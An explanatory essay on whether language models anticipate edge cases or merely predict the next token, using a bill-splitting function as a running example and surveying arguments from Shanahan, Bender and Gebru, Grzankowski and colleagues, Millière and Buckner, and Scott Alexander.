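# Do language models anticipate unforeseen cases, or only predict the next token?

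## What the dispute is about, and how a language model produces text

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one small piece at a time by estimating which piece is likely to come next. Their answers often deal with situations that the person asking never mentioned. Some people say the model anticipated these situations, while others say it only predicted the next piece of text, as it always does.

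Suppose a user asks for a function (a reusable piece of a program) that splits a restaurant bill equally. The obvious code divides the total by the number of people and rounds to the nearest cent. Three people sharing a bill of 100.00 then pay 33.33 each, which comes to 99.99, and a cent has gone missing. With zero people the code fails altogether, because division by zero has no answer. The user mentioned neither problem. The model replies with this:

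```python
def split_bill(total_cents, people):
    if people < 1:
        raise ValueError("There must be at least one person.")
    share, spare = divmod(total_cents, people)
    return [share + 1] * spare + [share] * (people - spare)
```

The `if` line and the one below it reject a bill with nobody to pay it and give the reason. The next line calculates each person's share in whole cents and how many cents remain. The last line distributes the remaining cents one per person, so the three people pay 33.34, 33.33 and 33.33. Programmers call inputs like these edge cases, meaning unusual situations in which an otherwise correct solution fails.

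### How the text gets written

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. In their university textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and together these probabilities form a probability distribution. In the textbook's example, the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33.

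The surrounding program turns these probabilities into text by sampling. It picks a token at random, with more likely tokens picked more often, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a token other than the most likely one. The program also sampled the check for zero people in the bill function one token at a time, with each token's probability depending on the user's request and all the code before it.

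The probabilities come from training, which starts with pretraining on a vast stock of existing text. The blog essay *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* shows how the sentence "The cat sat on the mat" becomes a series of small exercises. After "The" the right answer is "cat", after "The cat" it is "sat", and so on. After each exercise, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the right answer. The essay puts the number of repetitions in the tens of trillions. If programmers commonly check for zero before they divide, a model pretrained on their code will tend to give such a check a fairly high probability in similar places.

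A model that has only been pretrained continues a text rather than answering a question. Jurafsky and Martin reprint an early example in which a user asked a GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the model produced a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Developers address this in post-training. They first train the model on example instructions with good answers, where it still learns to predict tokens, but only those of the answer. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers, people or programs judge them, and the algorithm makes the better answers more likely.

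McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, describes the change in terms of why a token becomes more likely. In pretraining, the reason is that the token came next in an existing text, while in reinforcement learning it is that an answer containing the token earned a reward. McGoldrick compares two chess programs, one that has learned which move a grandmaster would probably play and one that has learned from its own games which move is most likely to win. In the bill function, the check can earn extra reward even if most published code leaves it out, but only if the program that judges the answers tests the function with zero people.

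Developers now train many models to write out their reasoning before they answer. A model produces the tokens of this reasoning in the same way as any others, and all later tokens depend on them. *Anticipation in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a small example. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had to arrange three simple functions so that an input of 4 produced 50. It gave an arrangement that produces 196. When instructed to try several arrangements before answering, it could find the right one. Similarly, a model might write "what if nobody is at the table?" in its reasoning, so that the case is already in the text when it writes code to handle an empty table.

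"Language model" can also mean two things, which Shanahan (2022) insists on keeping apart in *Talking About Large Language Models*. The bare model takes in a sequence of tokens and returns probabilities. The assistant people talk to is a larger system that samples from those probabilities, takes turns with the user and can sometimes call other programs. A system that can run code might try the bill function with zero people, get an error and then add the check. The user would see the same finished function as if the first draft had included the check.

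### Unforeseen by whom

The user who asked for the bill function may never have thought about an empty table, or may have thought of it and assumed that any competent programmer would handle it. The request is the same in both cases, and the model has only the request to work from. A case can therefore be missing from the request even though the user foresaw it. Such a case creates an unstated requirement, which is something a good answer must satisfy although the request does not mention it.

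Researchers can inspect a request much more easily than what somebody had in mind, which affects what they measure. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of real software changes in which the second fixed a defect introduced by the first. They gave models a description of the first change only, and checked that it did not reveal the defect. One example comes from Pytest, a tool for testing Python programs. A contributor changed how Pytest recognises a virtual environment, a self-contained folder of installed packages, so that it looked for a standard marker file. The change passed review. Twenty-three days later it emerged that environments made with another tool, conda, lack this file, and that Pytest was now wrongly picking up test files from inside installed packages. The people involved had missed this case, and the task description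 also left it out.

A case that surprises the user may still have appeared many times in the model's training data. The spare cent is an example, because programmers have written about it in public. *Allocation*, a documentation page for a code library that handles money, explains how to divide 5 cents between two people, with 70% going to one and 30% to the other. The exact shares are 3.5 and 1.5 cents. Rounding both up would take six cents, and rounding both down leaves one over, so the library rounds down and then hands out the remainder one cent at a time. *A Functional Approach to Penny-Precise Allocation*, from the investment company Betterment, describes the same problem in dividing a bonus of $1,234.56 among several accounts, where one exact share came to $382.7136. The company's engineers solved it by counting in whole cents and making the payments add up exactly.

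Shanahan means this last kind of novelty when writing that next-token prediction is enough to solve "previously unseen" reasoning problems. Calling a problem new in this sense is a much stronger claim than saying that the user didn't mention it. The Pytest defect shows how much the two can differ. It surprised everyone involved, but the repair has been public ever since and could be in the training data of later models. Patel and colleagues therefore treat whether models had memorised the repairs as a separate issue from whether the task description mentioned the defects.

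### What a model might anticipate

The thing anticipated is also ambiguous, and might be the model's own later text. The first line of the bill function takes the total in cents, which is an odd choice unless a later line will share out whole cents. Perhaps something inside the model already represented that later line when it wrote `total_cents`. Or perhaps nothing did, and `total_cents` was simply a likely name that then made a certain kind of continuation likely. *Anticipation in LLMs* looked for signs that GPT-3 and GPT-4 think ahead about what they will write, and found no clear case.

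Patel and colleagues use the same word for something outside the text, an input that the code will receive when people run it. Their "anticipation score" is the average share of the tests from the later repair that the model's code passes. Code that handles the awkward input gets the same score whether the model worked out the case beforehand or happened to choose a design that handles it. The score is therefore good evidence about the code but gives little evidence of how the model arrived at it.

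The object of anticipation may also be a need of the user. Friends settling up after dinner may not care about a cent, but a restaurant whose accounts have to balance will, and it may want the spare cent to go to a particular person. If its software also needs an empty table to produce an empty list, the error message in the model's code is a nuisance. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes this kind of anticipation in its account of helpfulness, which it contrasts with "naive instruction-following" and ties to care for people's deeper interests and intentions. The document states the company's aim but doesn't establish how often the models achieve it. Jurafsky and Martin report that current models tend not to ask clarifying questions, and so make wrong assumptions about what users want.

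Some apparent disagreements disappear once each side says which of these it means. A programmer who says that the model anticipated the empty table usually means that the code handles one. A sceptic who replies that models do not think ahead may mean that nothing in the model represented the end of the function while it was writing the beginning. Both claims can be true. Shanahan denies that a simple question-answering system understands at all what the person asking wants to know. A high score on the test that Patel and colleagues built would not refute him, because a program can handle every awkward input correctly without understanding who wants the result or why.

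### The two views, and a separate question about words

Other disagreements remain after the sorting. People who hold the only-prediction view think next-token prediction fully describes what the model does when it writes the bill function. They think saying that it "anticipated" the empty table either adds nothing to that description or misleads people about what a model is.

On the more-than-prediction view, "next-token prediction" describes a training task and a form of output, but not what the model does internally to perform the task. So a model could fit that description whether or not something in it had worked out the problem of the empty table before the check appeared.

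The two sides agree on a good deal. McGoldrick, who wants people to drop the phrase "next-token predictor", calls it incomplete but not strictly wrong. On the other side, a reader who commented on *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* pointed out that people who use the phrase don't deny that reinforcement learning exists. According to this reader, they mean that many of the models' shortcomings come from the very large part that next-token prediction plays in their development.

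The dispute is mostly over the word "just", which Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) think matters a lot. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, they argue that if everyone believed these systems were just predicting tokens, it would be hard to see how anyone could blame the systems for biased output or regard them as dangerous. People expect more of something that gives advice. Grzankowski et al. also distinguish the "just" claim from the better-known charge that language models are "stochastic parrots", which produce strings of words without knowing what the words mean. The claims differ because a device that predicts words might in principle be sensitive to meaning, and a real parrot mimics sounds without predicting words.

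Grzankowski and colleagues treat Shanahan as a clear proponent of the "just" claim because he had called it "an engineering fact" that next-token prediction is what a language model does. Shanahan (2024) rejects this reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. He writes that he was discussing how people should use words such as "belief" and had not meant to reduce the models to anything. He thinks "belief" fits a bare model badly but needs fewer caveats as a system gains the ability to take in images, look things up, run programs and finally act through a body.

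How to define "anticipation" is a separate question, as it is for "understanding", "emergence" and "belief". Two researchers could agree on every measurement of what happened inside the model as it wrote the line about zero people and still disagree about whether to call it anticipation. More measurements would not settle the disagreement, because the researchers would first have to agree on what the word requires.

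## The case that it is only next-token prediction

Anyone who thinks language models only predict the next token has to explain how such a model could handle an empty table that nobody had mentioned. Shanahan gives the fullest explanation. He called next-token prediction an "engineering fact" about these models, but did not mean that prediction is all there is to them.

### How prediction could be enough

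Shanahan argues that someone who prompts a language model with "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of public writing. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to both that question and the historical one. In the same way, "little star" is a good continuation of "Twinkle twinkle", and "the Shire" is a good end to a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed. The model does the same thing each time, although the first answer is a fact about the world, the second completes a line of a nursery rhyme, and the third is true only in a novel.

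By this account, the user who asks for a bill-splitting function is in effect asking what code tends to follow such a request. Programmers have written many functions that divide one number by another, often with a check for zero just before the division. Others, including Betterment's engineers, have publicly addressed the leftover cent. They wrote this code because a program had crashed or accounts had failed to balance, or because they foresaw such failures. The model reproduces patterns from that code without needing any foresight of its own.

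If nobody had written this exact function before, a model could not have produced it by copying. Shanahan accepts this, and he denies that models cut and paste fragments of their training text. He thinks a model captures an "unimaginably complex" distribution of the token sequences that a huge population of people has produced. In that writing, an attempt at a solution usually follows a problem and is often right, so the likely continuation of a new problem is an attempt to solve it, and sometimes a correct one. He stresses that this is a collective answer, not what an average person would say. The bill function could combine one programmer's caution about zero with another's habit of counting in cents, even if no single programmer had written both.

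Shanahan also shows how a pattern can extend to new material. If a prompt pairs "brink, brank" with "brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy" with "spluffy", and then gives "crick, crack", the likely continuation is "cruck". Nobody needs to have written that list before, as long as people have written plenty of lists whose items all follow one rule. He thinks a large enough model could plausibly acquire a fairly general mechanism for completing patterns. Such a mechanism would easily produce the check for zero people, since the pattern is very common and only the name `people` is particular to this function.

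This concedes quite a lot, because a general enough mechanism might include much of what other people call reasoning. Shanahan later clarified that he should have written that tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction, not "reduced to" it. He still doesn't accept that predicting well amounts to knowing. A model may have learned that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but he thinks it is a mistake to confuse this with knowing where Burundi is. His reason is that the bare model, whatever mechanisms it has developed inside, has nothing outside the text to check its words against.

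Shanahan's argument is weaker for code than for geography, because running the code can produce an error message, which is a check from outside the text. The argument applies best to a bare model that wrote the code without running it.

Post-training is another difficulty, though Shanahan thought it changed little. In his example, a model completes "Boris Frump is a", where Frump is an imaginary, divisive politician. Before training on human ratings, the model gives the continuation most likely in public writing. Afterwards, it gives one that is likely and would also please the raters. He considers this equivalent to adding many approved texts to the training data. That comparison worked better in 2022 than it does now, because developers can also reward a program for passing tests, as McGoldrick describes, and the rewarded program may be one that no person wrote or rated. In that case, a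 human author's foresight can't explain the check for zero, although if someone included a test with zero people, some of the foresight was the tester's.

### Stochastic parrots

Bender, Gebru and two colleagues base their argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) on how people use language. Language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, but a model's training text contains only the forms. People in conversation share background knowledge, know that they share it, and keep track of what the other person has in mind. Readers do much the same, building a rough picture of an author they have never met.

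People also read a model's text as if someone meant something by it. But Bender and Gebru argue that the text has no intention to communicate behind it, and no model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. They say it can't, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. They conclude that the coherence people find in the text is "in the eye of the beholder". They define a stochastic parrot as a system that stitches together linguistic forms from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, without any reference to meaning.

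In the bill function, "There must be at least one person" reads like a note from somebody who had pictured a table with nobody at it. If Bender and Gebru are right, the reader imagines that person. They also suggest distinguishing communicative intent from merely steering output towards a topic or style by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces.

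The phrase has since become a slogan. Singal, in *Here's An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid*, reports the researcher David Manheim's complaint that people repeat it without specifying an argument. The original passage makes at least two claims: that nobody can learn meaning from form alone, and that the system stitches text together haphazardly, without a model of the world. Researchers can test the second claim, since it concerns the system's internals. Shanahan's account doesn't need that claim and partly contradicts it, since he allows for general mechanisms and denies that the systems cut and paste text. The only-prediction view is stronger if it uses Shanahan's account to explain new answers, and Bender and Gebru's only to explain why readers see a mind behind them.

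### The sceptics in 2026

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, is probably the best-known sceptic, and her position in 2026 was the same as in 2021. In January, Bender and Inie (2026) wrote in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. They repeated a 1976 warning by the computer scientist Drew McDermott that a researcher who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what needed proving. McDermott said the researcher should call it "G0034" instead and see whether anyone still believes that it understands. The same test would apply to the claim that language models "anticipate" unforeseen cases.

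In her lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026), Bender repeated that language models have only form as their input. She recalled a thought experiment in which an intelligent octopus has access only to the form of language and learns only patterns in that form. She told El País that models imitate the way people use language (*Emily Bender y Alex Hanna*, 2026). She told El Español that readers imagine a mind behind the text that does not exist (*Emily Bender, experta en IA*, 2026).

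AI models have found counterexamples to two well-known mathematical conjectures, one from 1939 and one from 1946. A mathematician who describes both results in The Indian Express' *When machines do math* had assumed three years earlier that language models could retrieve information but not do original mathematics, and now writes that the assumption "has not aged well". A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years, followed on November 20. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

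How much this matters depends on the sceptical claim in question. Bender once told TIME that expecting a machine-learning system to learn what isn't in its training data is "expecting magic". This now looks wrong as a claim about what models can produce, because there was no published proof of the Riemann hypothesis to learn from. A sceptic can answer that the methods and ingredients were all in the data. That may be true, but most human mathematics also builds on existing methods and ingredients, and in this weaker form the claim no longer rules out any particular achievement.

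The proof doesn't refute the claim about meaning. If even flawless performance is no evidence of intelligence, then neither is proving a famous theorem. But this also means the claim can't help predict what models will get wrong. Understanding AI raises the more practical doubt that the kind of intelligence behind the proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so a model could prove famous theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

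*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), written in the month of the Riemann proof, still uses the engineering definition of a large language model as a machine that predicts the next token. That definition covers both the early GPT models and the one that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so readers can't learn much from it about what a given model can do.

### Explaining the foresight away

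Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, look at arguments that try to debunk talk of minds in language models by pointing to where the models' behaviour comes from. In a superfluity argument, the mental explanation is unnecessary because another explanation already does the work. In an exclusion argument, the causal history of the behaviour rules the mental explanation out. Either kind can appeal to how the model was trained or to the mechanism that produces its text. For the check in the bill function, the four versions would go roughly like this:

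| | Superfluity | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | The training data is full of checks for zero, and this accounts for the line without any foresight. | Foresight about an empty table takes experience of tables, bills and people, and the model has had only text. |
| **Mechanism** | The program sampled one likely token after another, and this accounts for the line without any foresight. | The model multiplies large arrays of numbers, and no process of that kind can foresee anything. |

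A superfluity argument has to pass two tests, which Grzankowski and colleagues call "Competition" and "Better Explanation". Accepting one of the two explanations must mean rejecting the other, and the debunking explanation must be the better one.

Most versions of this argument have difficulty with the first test. People explain what a person does by describing neurons and also by describing beliefs, and they don't usually think the first explanation rules out the second. Anyone who says a model "only predicts tokens" must therefore either dismiss human minds on the same grounds or explain why the two cases differ. Some philosophers think the two kinds of explanation compete even in humans, on the grounds that physical causes are enough to produce every action, but this means giving up the ordinary idea that people do things because they want to.

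The training version of the argument has a similar problem, because next-token prediction includes many other tasks. Predicting what follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can be a task in logic. Training on such examples doesn't show whether a model has learned to reason or has learned something else.

One argument about consciousness plausibly passes the first test. The training data contains many descriptions of what experiences feel like, and Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this may fully explain why a model produces such descriptions, and so compete with the explanation that the model has experiences.

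On the second test, debunkers usually claim that their explanation is simpler because it doesn't involve mental states. Simplicity decides the matter only if the explanations are otherwise equally good, and Grzankowski and colleagues think they are not. "It predicted the next token" fits every possible output, so it gives no reason to expect one output over another. In a Sally-Anne test, Sally's marble is moved while she is away, and the model must say where she will look for it. If a model passes because it can track what others believe, we can expect it to pass other tests of the same ability. A debunker may predict that the model will fail once the story changes slightly. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns, and that next-token prediction is compatible with both superficial matching and real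 ability. They conclude that current superfluity arguments don't succeed, though they allow that a better one might.

In the bill example, the general argument fails both tests. The model would have been predicting likely tokens even if it had worked out the problem of the empty table, and even if it had left the check out. A narrower claim does better. Perhaps checks for zero are so common above a division that the model writes one whatever the function is for. This competes with the idea that the model worked out what happens when nobody is at the table. If it is right, the model should add the check even where zero would do no harm, and should miss equally serious problems that programmers rarely guard against in public code. If the model did both, the debunking explanation would be the better one. But the argument would then rest on evidence about this model and this check, not on the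 fact that language models predict tokens.

The parrot argument is an exclusion argument, because Bender and Gebru infer from how a language model was trained that it cannot represent the reader's mind. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent people's intentions because this helps it predict what they write, or because later training rewards it for satisfying those intentions. It is hard to prove that this hasn't happened. An exclusion argument also needs a premise about what some mental state requires, such as that pain requires a body, and cognitive scientists still disagree about such premises.

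Grzankowski and colleagues put the burden of proof on the debunker, partly because they treat people's readiness to see minds in chatbots as evidence, though evidence that could be overturned. Bender and Gebru think this readiness causes the illusion, so they would hardly accept it as a starting point. Much of the disagreement is about whether it counts as evidence. The bill function seems a poor case for exclusion, because division by zero is arithmetic, and text contains plenty of arithmetic. Exclusion is more plausible for facts about what the people at the table want, such as whether friends splitting a dinner bill would mind about a cent.

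### The same output from a different process

An experienced programmer might have written the same `if` line as the model. Concluding that the model therefore thought of the empty table as the programmer did would mean inferring the same process from the same output. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) calls this inference the "ascription fallacy", a term it credits to Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc.

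Da Pelo and colleagues' main example is Centaur, a language model further trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its makers, a different group of researchers, proposed it as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues object that this accuracy is unsurprising, because the training rewarded agreement with human choices, and that many different internal mechanisms could have produced it. They also tested other language models on one of the experiments, a standard task in research on learning from rewards. These models had no special training on the task and were only given information about its structure, but they matched human behaviour about as well as Centaur did, and in some comparisons the difference was not statistically significant. A close match with human choices is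 therefore weak evidence that Centaur chooses the way people do.

The inference is fallacious, but that doesn't show that the processes differ. Nor would a difference show that the model can't anticipate cases. Da Pelo and colleagues compare current AI systems to an aeroplane, which flies, but by quite different means from a bird. Their argument is a reason not to say that the model anticipated the empty table in the way a programmer would, but the model may have done so in some way of its own. The opposite mistake, which philosophers call the redescription fallacy, is to conclude that a system lacks some ability because its workings can be described in terms of tokens or arithmetic.

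### Misplaced trust

Some sceptics are less concerned with what is inside the model than with how descriptions of it affect people. Bender and Inie argue that human-sounding descriptions encourage misplaced trust and over-reliance, and draw attention away from the people responsible for a system. Bender and Gebru give an example from machine translation, where fluent output can hide an error. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a program translated his Arabic Facebook post, "good morning", into Hebrew as "attack them".

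Shanahan has a similar worry about reasoning. People can trust a conventional theorem prover because each step of its computation follows the logic of the problem. He says that to trust a bare model's arguments in the same way, they would first have to find a mechanism inside it that also follows that logic. Mathematicians avoided this problem with the Riemann proof by running it through several independent proof-checkers, so they didn't have to trust Claude's reasoning or decide whether "reasoning" was the right word for it.

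Someone who asks for a bill function rarely goes to such trouble, and may stop looking for other problem cases if told that the model anticipated them. At least one remains, because the function expects the total in cents. If a user enters 100 for a bill of 100 dollars split among three people, it returns 34, 33 and 33. These look like sensible shares in dollars and add up to 100, but one person pays a dollar more than the others and no error message appears. A human programmer could have made the same mistake, so it does not prove the only-prediction view. Still, users would know more exactly what has been dealt with if they were told that the code rejects a bill with nobody to pay it, rather than that the model anticipated the problem cases.

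## The case that it is more than next-token prediction

People who think language models do more than predict tokens accept that the model generated the bill function one token at a time. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, grants that "next-token predictor" accurately describes the mechanism, but considers it a misconception to treat the phrase as a complete account or as a reason to dismiss the systems as trivial. Four arguments suggest that less follows from the phrase than many sceptics suppose.

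### Hammers and strings

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) argues against the redescription fallacy, the mistake of denying that a system has some ability just because a more basic description also fits it. Its example is a piano, which is a collection of hammers that strike strings but can still produce harmony. Similarly, people can think even though their brains are collections of firing neurons.

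Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the fallacy to two mistakes. Critics forget that developers keep training models after pretraining, and they treat a system's training objective as a full description of what it does. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call the habit "Justaism" and object that people label models as "just" something simple without specifying which critical capacity the models lack or showing that they lack it.

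In the bill example, the model has to work out that the number of people might be zero and that the division would then fail. A sceptic could try to show that no next-token predictor can do this. Such arguments sometimes succeed. For example, a description of a piano's hammers and strings explains why it can't slide smoothly between notes as a violin can. Complexity theorists have also proved that transformers, the type of network behind language models, cannot solve certain problems unless their design or the way they are run changes. But a similar proof that they cannot notice a possible zero seems unlikely.

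A stronger sceptical argument is that some basic descriptions of how a system works do show that it isn't intelligent. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each remark in a gigantic database of possible exchanges. Most philosophers agree that Blockhead is not intelligent, because it only looks things up. Perhaps "it only predicts tokens" is a loose way of saying the same about language models.

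Millière and Buckner reply that models are not literally Blockheads. Models memorise some of their training text word for word, but they can memorise only a limited amount, and they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. Millière and Buckner take more seriously the suspicion that models do well on cases close to their training examples and badly on cases further away. This may explain the check for zero, but researchers would have to test that.

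### Wallpaper cleaner and WD-40

A thorough reductionist would go past token prediction and say that language models only crunch numbers. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski and colleagues ask why so few people say this. They answer that developers adjusted the numbers to predict words, and that this purpose makes the model a word predictor. But if purpose determines what a model is, later purposes should count too.

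A thing acquires a new function only if someone redevelops it for a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. Children started playing with it, and the manufacturer then added colours and moulds to make it a better toy, so it is now a toy. WD-40's makers developed it to displace water, which is what the "WD" stands for. Many people use it to lubricate hinges or remove rust, but Grzankowski and colleagues find little evidence that the company has changed the basic product for these uses. They conclude that it is still a water displacer that happens to be good at lubricating.

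Post-training looks like redevelopment, since developers change the model to make it better at answering questions and giving advice. An assistant such as ChatGPT would then resemble Play-Doh, which was sold as a wallpaper cleaner before it was reworked into a toy. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) supports a similar conclusion with the theory that a system's task depends on the behaviour its training stabilised. Pretraining stabilises probable continuations. Training on human ratings then selects against inappropriate answers because they are inappropriate, so the model can acquire the task of giving appropriate ones.

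In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in The Argument, Kelsey Piper illustrates how a pure text predictor differs from today's assistants. Piper ran a small one on a laptop and asked it who was president in 1880. It continued with invented facts in the style of a history textbook, which is not how today's assistants respond.

Lin explains that post-training changes the same internal numbers that hold a model's knowledge and skills, so no untouched predictor remains underneath. Some of Piper's readers were therefore wrong about the engineering when they replied that post-training only adds layers on top of a machine that basically runs on next-token prediction. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers built some of its political censorship into those internal numbers. Outsiders who wanted to remove that part of the censorship had to retrain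 or edit the model, because there was no separate filter to switch off.

A more serious difficulty is that a thing's function is what it is for, and things often fail to do what they are for. A smoke alarm with a flat battery still has the function of detecting smoke. If developers have trained a model to write reliable code, then dealing with an empty table is part of its job, and leaving out the check is a failure. For a pure predictor, leaving it out would be a failure only if the check was the likely continuation. This changes how people should judge the model, but it doesn't show that the model does its job well or works anything out in doing it. The argument also doesn't apply to a model that has only been pretrained. If such a model wrote the bill function, it would still be a next-token predictor by the Play-Doh standard.

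### What the short description leaves out

The second argument from Grzankowski and colleagues does cover such models. They imagine one system that answers questions about baseball and another that gives baking advice. The baseball system is very good at listing who pitched no-hitters (games in which the opposing team never gets a hit) in the 1970s, but it is little help with whisking an egg. Both systems predict the next token, so that description can't explain why they differ.

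Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with the gene's-eye view in biology, which George Williams first set out and Richard Dawkins made famous. On that view, natural selection acts only on genes. They think it appealed to people because it explained how living things get built, which seemed to leave nothing else to explain. But genes have to work together in a genome, and development also depends on an organism's surroundings. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, such as genes, which pass on copies of themselves, from interactors, such as rabbits, which interact with their surroundings and so determine which copies survive.

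The comparison matches tokens to genes, and sentences and paragraphs to the larger units that genes build. A model writes a paragraph by predicting tokens, but it can do this well only because it has learned how tokens relate to one another across long stretches of text. Grzankowski and colleagues think these relations include grammar and possibly meaning. The bill function has this kind of structure, because its first line counts in cents to suit its last line. Treating `total_cents` as merely a likely name leaves out that connection.

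Proponents also point to a mathematical link between reinforcement learning and evolution. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, each success gives a response more weight, so the learner chooses it more often. These weights behave like population shares in evolution, where successful individuals leave more offspring and their type makes up more of the population. The parallel is looser for pretraining, because the training data supplies the right token and the model doesn't have to produce it first.

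A sceptic can easily answer the baseball puzzle by pointing out that one system learned from text about baseball and the other from text about baking. This explanation relies only on next-token prediction and the training data, and it is surely correct. Millière and Buckner describe a similar doubt about chess, that it is unsurprising for a model to suggest plausible moves if its training data contains thousands of games. Grzankowski and colleagues would have a stronger example if two models had learned from the same code and still treated unusual inputs differently.

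Sometimes the token level gives the better explanation. Language models were notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski and colleagues explain that a model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", and so has no direct access to the letters. GPT-3 read the number 940 as one token and 941 as two, which according to Millière and Buckner largely explains why such models struggled with arithmetic. Describing the models as answering questions would not reveal these causes. Similarly, some genes spread at the expense of the rest of the genome, and a biologist who studied only whole organisms would miss them. Each level explains things that the other leaves out, so it is wrong to say that models "just" predict the next token, which implies that the token level explains everything.

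### Brains that predict

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, Scott Alexander argues that calling an AI a next-token predictor confuses the process that shaped it with what goes on inside it. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction, and a monk can use an evolved brain to choose celibacy.

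Evolution also gave people brains that learn. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts itself when it is wrong. A child learns addition partly because addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". The child ends up adding without any sense of predicting anything. Alexander thinks next-token prediction trains a model in much the same way, and the model may learn ordinary arithmetic or facts about tigers as a result.

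Alexander illustrates what training can leave inside a model with a study by Anthropic researchers of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is about as pure a next-token task as there is. They found that the model tracks its position in the line along a curve through six dimensions and makes comparisons by rotating such curves. Training on the next token produced this method, but no one would have expected it from the phrase "next-token prediction".

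The comparison with brains depends on a theory that might be wrong. Friston and Parr (2026) write in *The phantastic organ* that the broader idea behind the theory, perception as inference, now dominates neuroscience, but they advocate that idea. If the theory is wrong, Alexander still has the comparison with evolution, though Alexander says this is slightly off because evolution corresponds more closely to the companies that design the models.

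Some of the same theorists also think that brains and language models differ in an important way. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), including Friston, argue that living things have to predict and control what their own actions will do to them, because their lives depend on it, while generative AI learns passively, without a body or a world to act on. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) saw more of a resemblance, treating language models as an unusual kind of predictive agent that at the time lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results.

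Many coding assistants now have a version of that loop, since they can run the code they write and respond to errors. But the model's weights stay fixed during use, so an error changes what the assistant does next in that session without changing the model itself. The assistant's survival also doesn't depend on getting the bill right. Pezzulo and colleagues could fairly say that their main point still stands.

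Even if the comparison with brains holds, it shows only that a system shaped by prediction can think. If predictive coding is true of human brains, it is presumably true of mouse brains too, and mice can't reason as humans do. Alexander writes that the inside of a model "probably" looks like a model of the world. That may well be right, but it doesn't follow from the levels argument, which would apply equally to a system that had learned only shallow habits.

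### How much more is it?

People who say that a model does more than predict tokens may mean several things. The most cautious claim is that a different description explains its behaviour better. Lin makes roughly this claim, describing models as capable simulators of text and of task performance. Lin recommends specifying what a system can reliably do and under what conditions, and using words such as "belief" and "intention" only for carefully defined functional roles. A claim of this kind, such as "This model guards against zero in nearly all the functions where zero would cause a crash", would be useful to know and doesn't attribute a mind to the model.

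A bolder claim is that mental words are justified when they predict behaviour. In what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, one assumes that a system is rational, gives it the beliefs and goals it ought to have, and works out what it would do. Someone taking this stance towards a coding model might assume that it wants the program to work and knows that nothing can be divided by zero. They would predict that the model also guards against an empty list when it calculates an average, and that it drops the check from the bill calculation if the user explains that another part of the program already rejects empty tables.

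Such predictions can fail. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski and colleagues report that models still gave this answer even in versions where the mother was the parent who died. Someone could have predicted this by assuming that the models were recalling a famous riddle, but not by assuming that they were following the story. People make similar mistakes, though. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many readily give a number, although the Ark was Noah's. Such a mistake is evidence against one mental description of the model in one sort of case, but other mental descriptions may still predict its behaviour well.

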